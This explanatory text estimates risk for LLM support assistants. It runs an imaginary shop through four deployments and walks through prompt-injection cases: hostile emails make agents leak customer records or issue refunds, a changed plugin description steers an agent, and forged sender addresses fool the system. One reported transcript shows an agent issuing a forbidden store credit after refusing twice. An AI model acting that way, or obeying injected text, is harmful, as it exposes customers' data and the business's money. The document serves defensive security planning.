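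The earlier estimate for this path was an expected loss of $500 to $40,000 a year. Suppose the team now restricts recipients to addresses that the employee typed, removes guests from calendar entries and blocks remote images. Testers then make 60 varied, adaptive attempts, and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/60, or 5%. If the chance that a persistent attacker tries in a given year is at most 50%, then

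highest plausible expected loss = 50% × 5% × $250,000 = $6,250 a year

A further control that costs $15,000 a year would be hard to justify by expected loss alone. The company must also be able to survive losing $250,000 at once. A record of the decision could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider's email makes the assistant send private mail out of the company |
| Decision | Reduce, then accept the rest |
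| Owner | The head of operations |
| Evidence | 60 adaptive tests of the deployed version, and a test of each rule with a request it must reject |
| Residual risk | Up to 2.5% a year, with a loss of about $250,000 |
| Not covered | False statements in answers, flaws in the mail software |
| Expires | In six months, or when the model, prompt, functions, plugins or data sources change |

The owner of an accepted risk should be a named person who is accountable for any loss and has the authority to switch the assistant off. A developer with a launch deadline is a poor choice. The acceptance's expiry date should also have a consequence, such as turning off the send function until the owner renews the decision, because people will probably ignore the date otherwise.

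### Dividing responsibility with suppliers

OWASP divides responsibility according to how a company gets its model.

| Arrangement | What the company is responsible for |
|---|---|
| A supplier hosts the model | The application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring |
| The company runs someone else's model | All of these, plus choosing the model, checking its files, isolating it, patching it and providing enough capacity |
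| The company trains or adapts a model | Also the training data, the training process, the evaluation, the resulting model and the decision to release it |

Fine-tuning a hosted model falls between the first and last rows, because the company and the supplier share the work.

The office assistant uses a hosted model, so nearly every control in its record is the company's job. The model's supplier can make the model more resistant but doesn't know which addresses an employee meant to write to. A plugin's supplier should fix and announce flaws in its code, while the company decides what the plugin can reach and when to remove it.

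Suppliers' test results can go in the record as evidence, but the named owner still decides. The contract should require suppliers to give notice of model changes, security flaws and incidents. If a supplier won't agree, the company should choose an earlier expiry date and repeat its tests on a fixed schedule.

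## One customer-support assistant in four deployments

An imaginary online shop uses one hosted model for customer support. In deployment A, employees paste text into a window and receive drafts. In B, a public chatbot on the shop's website answers from published help pages. In C, the assistant reads customer email, searches all order records and replies automatically. D adds refunds of up to $200 and a third-party plugin for customer records. A test of the model alone would give the same result for all four, but the risk assessments differ a lot.

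| | A: drafts for staff | B: public chatbot | C: automatic replies | D: C plus refunds and a plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What employees type; customer messages they paste | What any visitor types; the shop's help pages | Email from anyone; all order records | As C, plus the plugin's descriptions and results |
| Assets | Customer details in pasted text | The shop's reputation, its legal position, the model budget | Every customer's records; the shop's email address | As C, plus money and the plugin's credential |
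| Actions | Display a draft | Display an answer | Search orders; send a reply | As C, plus pay a refund; call the plugin |
| Main path | Customer's message → draft → employee sends it | Visitor's question → wrong answer → visitor relies on it | Stranger's email → order search → reply to the stranger | As C; also email → refund, and plugin description → records sent to the plugin's supplier |
| Top risk | An employee sends a wrong draft | The shop has to pay for a wrong answer | A stranger obtains other customers' records | A stranger obtains other customers' records |
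| Second risk | A customer's text manipulates the draft | Strangers use the model at the shop's expense | A false promise goes out without review | Someone collects many refunds |
| Third risk | The model's supplier receives private details it doesn't need | An embarrassing answer spreads online | Replies to a forged address reach someone who never wrote | The plugin's supplier receives records it shouldn't |
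| Drops out | Record searches, refunds, use by strangers | Record theft, refunds, most indirect injection | Refund fraud, plugin attacks | Nothing from C, though some risks fall below third place |

Threats to training drop out everywhere, because the supplier trains the model and the shop uses it unchanged.

### Deployment A: drafts for staff

An attacker can reach A only through text that an employee decides to paste. A customer's complaint might contain hidden instructions to offer a full refund, and the model might put the offer in its draft, but an employee would still have to send it. Employees have little reason to attack the assistant themselves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that users gain nothing by injecting instructions into an assistant with no more access than they already have.

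Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem. If a draft gives a customer 60 days to return a lamp when the policy allows 30, a busy employee may not notice. Displaying the relevant policy beside the draft would help. Employees may also send a customer's whole message, including the address and phone number, to the model's supplier when the model needs only one sentence of it.

The assessment excludes record theft because A can't look anything up, but this depends on how people use it. An employee who pastes in a spreadsheet of 500 orders to get a summary adds an asset that the assessment didn't cover. The window should also display drafts as plain text, since loading a remote image could leak whatever else is in the context.

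### Deployment B: a public chatbot

Anyone can try to manipulate B, but it has no private records to reveal and no functions to misuse. Indirect injection is unlikely because the shop wrote the help pages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this risk low for a similar chatbot at a furniture retailer, as long as it doesn't retrieve product reviews. An employee could still plant instructions in a help page, but the shop could probably identify them.

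Visitors may want free use of the model or an embarrassing screenshot. Screenshots are weak evidence that a bot actually misbehaved. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that viral posts showed support bots at McDonald's and Chipotle writing computer code. A source told the magazine that McDonald's had investigated internally and found no evidence of this, and Chipotle said its post was Photoshopped. But the article treats a similar case at Amazon as real, in which users got around the shopping restrictions on its assistant, Rufus, and used the underlying model for free. Researchers also got Rufus to list places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

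A common defense is a classifier that decides whether each question is about the shop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can put a relevant question and an irrelevant one in the same message, and the classifier can give only one verdict for both. Spending limits for each visitor and for the whole chatbot would cap the cost whatever people ask.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

B's largest risk is giving a customer a wrong answer, which can happen without an attacker. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with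 the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the refund.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

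Business Law Today notes that this is not a court decision, and a tribunal elsewhere could decide differently. Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the case doesn't settle whether clear terms would have protected it. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case isn't evidence of how often language models make such mistakes.

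The decision is still a good reason for the shop not to rely on a link or a disclaimer to correct a wrong answer. The damages were small, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake with many customers. If 200 customers each lost as much as Moffatt did, the damages would be about C$130,000. For returns, warranties and prices, the chatbot could display the policy word for word instead of paraphrasing it, though the shop would still have to check that the chatbot picks the right policy.

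### Deployment C: the sender is the attacker

C has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: text from strangers, private records and a way to send them out. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated the risk on a replica of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had used to promote Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, any incoming email could trigger the replica, which then acted without an employee clicking or approving anything. One hostile email made it reply with the whole contents of an internal file. Another made it search the customer database and send back dozens of records.

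Zenity reported the flaw in February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix in April. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix mainly added classifiers, so new wording could still get through. The demonstration used only test data.

A developer might respond by allowing the assistant to reply only to the sender. This rule would protect the office assistant from a stranger who wants mail forwarded to a different address. But in C, the attacker is the sender, so the reply delivers the stolen records to them.

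The records are safe if the assistant can't find them in the first place. OWASP recommends running each action in the context of the specific user, with the minimum privileges. Customers have no login to the order database, so the shop's software has to create an equivalent restriction:

1. The software authenticates the sender and finds the matching customer account.
2. It starts a new context for that email, with nothing from other customers' conversations.
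3. It fixes the customer number in the search function. The model can supply an order number or a keyword, but can't change the customer.
4. The database rejects any request for another customer's orders.
5. The reply goes to the address in the customer's account, even if the email asks for a different one.

An attacker can now fully control the model and still get only the records of the account they wrote from.

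The restriction depends on authentication, however, and the address in an email's "from" line is easy to forge. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes tests by the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire, who used forged addresses to make support chatbots treat him as a genuine customer. destinationCRM's *AI in CRM* describes a related vulnerability called BodySnatcher, in which some support systems recognized a user by an email address and a shared key that never changed, so anyone with both could give instructions as a supervisor. The shop should at least verify that each email really came from the domain it names. For anything sensitive, it could send a link that requires the customer to sign in. An attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox may still get that customer's records.

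C's third risk is that an attacker can forge someone's address and make the shop send that person an unrequested reply, perhaps with text the attacker chose. This can happen even if no data leaks. If the sender matches no account, the assistant could send only a fixed acknowledgment.

The path may also run through other software. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni put instructions in a support ticket on ServiceNow, a platform for managing such requests. The agent that read the ticket had other agents retrieve data from someone else's ticket and email it out. ServiceNow said the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. Costello thinks only human approval could fix the problem. That seems too pessimistic for C, because a search restriction that every agent inherits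 would also stop this leak.

### Deployment D: the first estimate

D can leak records and lose money. In a test described in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, a simple prompt injection made an agent disclose several customers' records and led to financial fraud.

All the figures for D are invented. The shop receives 20,000 emails a month. One in 2,000 is hostile, and each hostile email has a 1% chance of success. The shop has not yet restricted the order search.

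Attempts = 20,000 ÷ 2,000 = 10 a month

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% a month

Expected successes = 10 × 1% = 0.1 a month

| Path | Expected successes | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email → refund | 0.1 | $200 | $20 |
| Email → leak of order records | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |

A 9.6% monthly chance may sound tolerable, but if the attempts are independent, it becomes about 70% over a year.

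Every extra refund costs another $200, but a second leak of the same records would do much less harm than the first, so for the leak it is better to multiply the loss by the chance of at least one success. This gives 9.6% × $500,000 = $47,800, which is almost the same as the simple product here but would be much lower if attacks were frequent.

The table gives both paths ten attempts and the same success rate, which is unlikely to be right. Some senders will want money and others data, and the model may resist one request better than the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked agents in more than 50 simulated services. Attacks succeeded more often in communication services such as Gmail than in finance-related ones such as PayPal. This suggests the leak could have the higher success rate.

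The evidence for refunds is more direct. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as a retail support agent. A simulated customer invented a story, adjusted it to the agent's replies and kept asking for something the shop's policy prohibited. On average, the agents took a forbidden action or made another unauthorized change in 17.3% of these conversations. The rate was 6.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's headline failure rate of 39.3% would exaggerate the shop's losses, because more than half of those failures were legitimate requests that the agent didn't complete.

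These rates are per conversation, and a conversation could include many messages. The study covered only 17 kinds of scenario, not all involving refunds. The invented 1% could be reasonable for a single email from a stranger, but it looks low for a customer who keeps writing.

### When an attacker reuses a working message

Suppose that one of the ten attempts succeeds and the attacker sends the same message again from many accounts. The success rate is now 50%, and the attacker makes 1,000 attempts:

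1,000 × 50% × $200 = $100,000

At the original rate, 1,000 attempts would have cost only $2,000. The $200 limit doesn't prevent the larger loss because every refund is within it, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds.

Suppose genuine customers normally receive $1,000 a day in automatic refunds, and the shop sets a total limit of $2,000 a day. An attacker can take about $1,000 before further refunds have to wait for an employee. If the employee investigates immediately, the loss stops there. If the limit resets each morning and nobody investigates, the attacker could take about $30,000 in a month. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger an alert, and automatic refunds should stay off until an employee restores them. An attacker could also use up the limit on purpose to make genuine customers wait, but that would cost the shop much less.

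The search restriction doesn't protect refunds, because the attacker may be a genuine customer who can pass any authentication check. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested agents against users who try to get around refund and cancellation rules for personal benefit.

The refund function should itself check whether this customer placed the order, how much they paid, whether the return arrived, and whether the shop has already issued a refund. In one of Hashemi Rad and colleagues' transcripts, a customer claimed that a supervisor had approved a store credit. The agent correctly explained that it could find no approval and refused twice. It then issued the credit anyway, to see whether the system would reject the request. The system had no such check, so the customer received $129.99.

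Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested two defenses. Rules in ordinary software, based on the policy and the order database, reduced forbidden and unauthorized actions from 17.3% to 8.4% of hostile conversations. In 1,242 conversations with honest customers, they never blocked an authorized action. When a second model checked each action against the policy instead, the rate was 6.6%, but the model permanently blocked authorized actions in 101 of the honest conversations. The software rules seem the better starting point for the shop. They can't check some claims, such as whether a lamp arrived broken, so an employee should handle refunds that depend on the customer's word.

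These rules should stay just as strict after a customer has made a legitimate request. When the simulated customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate request, the agents' overall failure rate rose by 17 percentage points on average.

### The plugin needs its own estimate

The 1-in-2,000 rate for hostile email doesn't apply to an attack by the plugin's supplier, or by someone who has broken into the supplier's systems. Microsoft (2026) describes a tool-description attack on an agent that handles invoices. After the company approves a tool for checking bank details, the attacker changes the tool's description to instruct the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to its request. The analyst who asked a routine question sees only a normal answer.

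In D, a changed description could contain a similar request for order records. The limit on who receives replies wouldn't help, because the records would leave through the plugin. Chen and colleagues also found that instructions in tools generally succeeded more often than instructions in the content an agent reads. If the shop guesses a 0.2% monthly chance of a successful attack by this route, the expected loss is 0.2% × $500,000 = $1,000 a month. The shop has almost no evidence for the 0.2%, which is the main weakness of this estimate.

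The plugin can also undo the restriction on order searches if it accepts any customer's name, because an attacker can then ask the assistant to look up other people through it. The shop's software should set the customer number in both functions, and the plugin should receive only that number.

### Does the ranking change?

The share of hostile emails is perhaps the least certain input, but it can't change the order of the two email paths in the first estimate because it multiplies both expected losses by the same factor. Even if only 1 email in 20,000 were hostile, the expected losses would be $2 for refunds and $5,000 for the leak.

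The order can change when the inputs differ between paths. A leak costs $500,000 and a successful refund costs $200, so refunds have the larger expected loss only if the shop expects more than 2,500 of them for every leak. In every row of the next table except the first, attackers use nine of the ten hostile emails to seek refunds and one to seek records.

| Assumptions | Refunds, per month | Leak, per month | Larger |
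|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts on each path, 1% success | $20 | $50,000 | Leak |
| Nine and one, 1% success | $18 | $5,000 | Leak |
| Refund attempts succeed 17.3% of the time | $311 | $5,000 | Leak |
| Refund attempts succeed 17.3% of the time and leak attempts 0.05% | $311 | $250 | Refunds |
| Refund attempts succeed 17.3% of the time, and a leak costs $20,000 | $311 | $200 | Refunds |
| 1% success, plus a 10% monthly chance of the 1,000-message attack | $10,018 | $5,000 | Refunds |
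| 1% success, with searches restricted so that a leak costs $1,000 | $18 | $10 | Refunds |

The leak still ranks first if refund attempts succeed much more often, but it can fall to second if stealing records is also much harder, or would cost the shop much less, than the shop thought. Reuse is the only change in attacker behavior here that reverses the order by itself. The $100,000 from reuse isn't directly comparable to the leak's $50,000 because it assumes that the attacker already has a working message, so the table multiplies it by a 10% chance. With a working message for stealing records, an attacker would cause a $500,000 loss.

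The uncertainty hardly affects what the shop should do first. It should fix the customer number and add a total refund limit before it launches D, because both are modest software changes and each removes most of the loss on its path. The ranking is more useful for deciding what to test next. Once the searches are restricted, another month of testing for record theft by email would probably achieve less than testing the refund rules and the plugin.

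### Changes that require reassessment

A small change can bring back a risk that the first table ruled out.

| Change | Example | What the shop has to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| New source | B starts to answer from product reviews | Indirect injection, since strangers now write some of what the chatbot reads |
| New plugin | C gains a parcel-tracking service | What the supplier receives, and whose text comes back |
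| New action | B offers to email visitors a transcript | Every path from a visitor's text to someone else's inbox |
| New user group | The shop opens C to resellers | The search restriction, since one reseller's account may cover thousands of people's orders |
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Success rates and the accuracy of answers; the paths stay the same |

The transcript feature would let B send email as well as display answers. Its risk is the easiest to underestimate because the feature sounds like a convenience. Heaton reports that De Ceukelaire used one to make a company send a phishing email from its own trusted address.

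OWASP adds that a new prompt, policy or threshold can also invalidate earlier evidence. The shop knows about its own changes, but a supplier may update a model or a plugin's description without asking. Software can compare the running configuration with the assessed one every day and switch off whatever a change affects. If the plugin's description changes, D can keep answering questions about orders without the plugin until someone reviews the new text.
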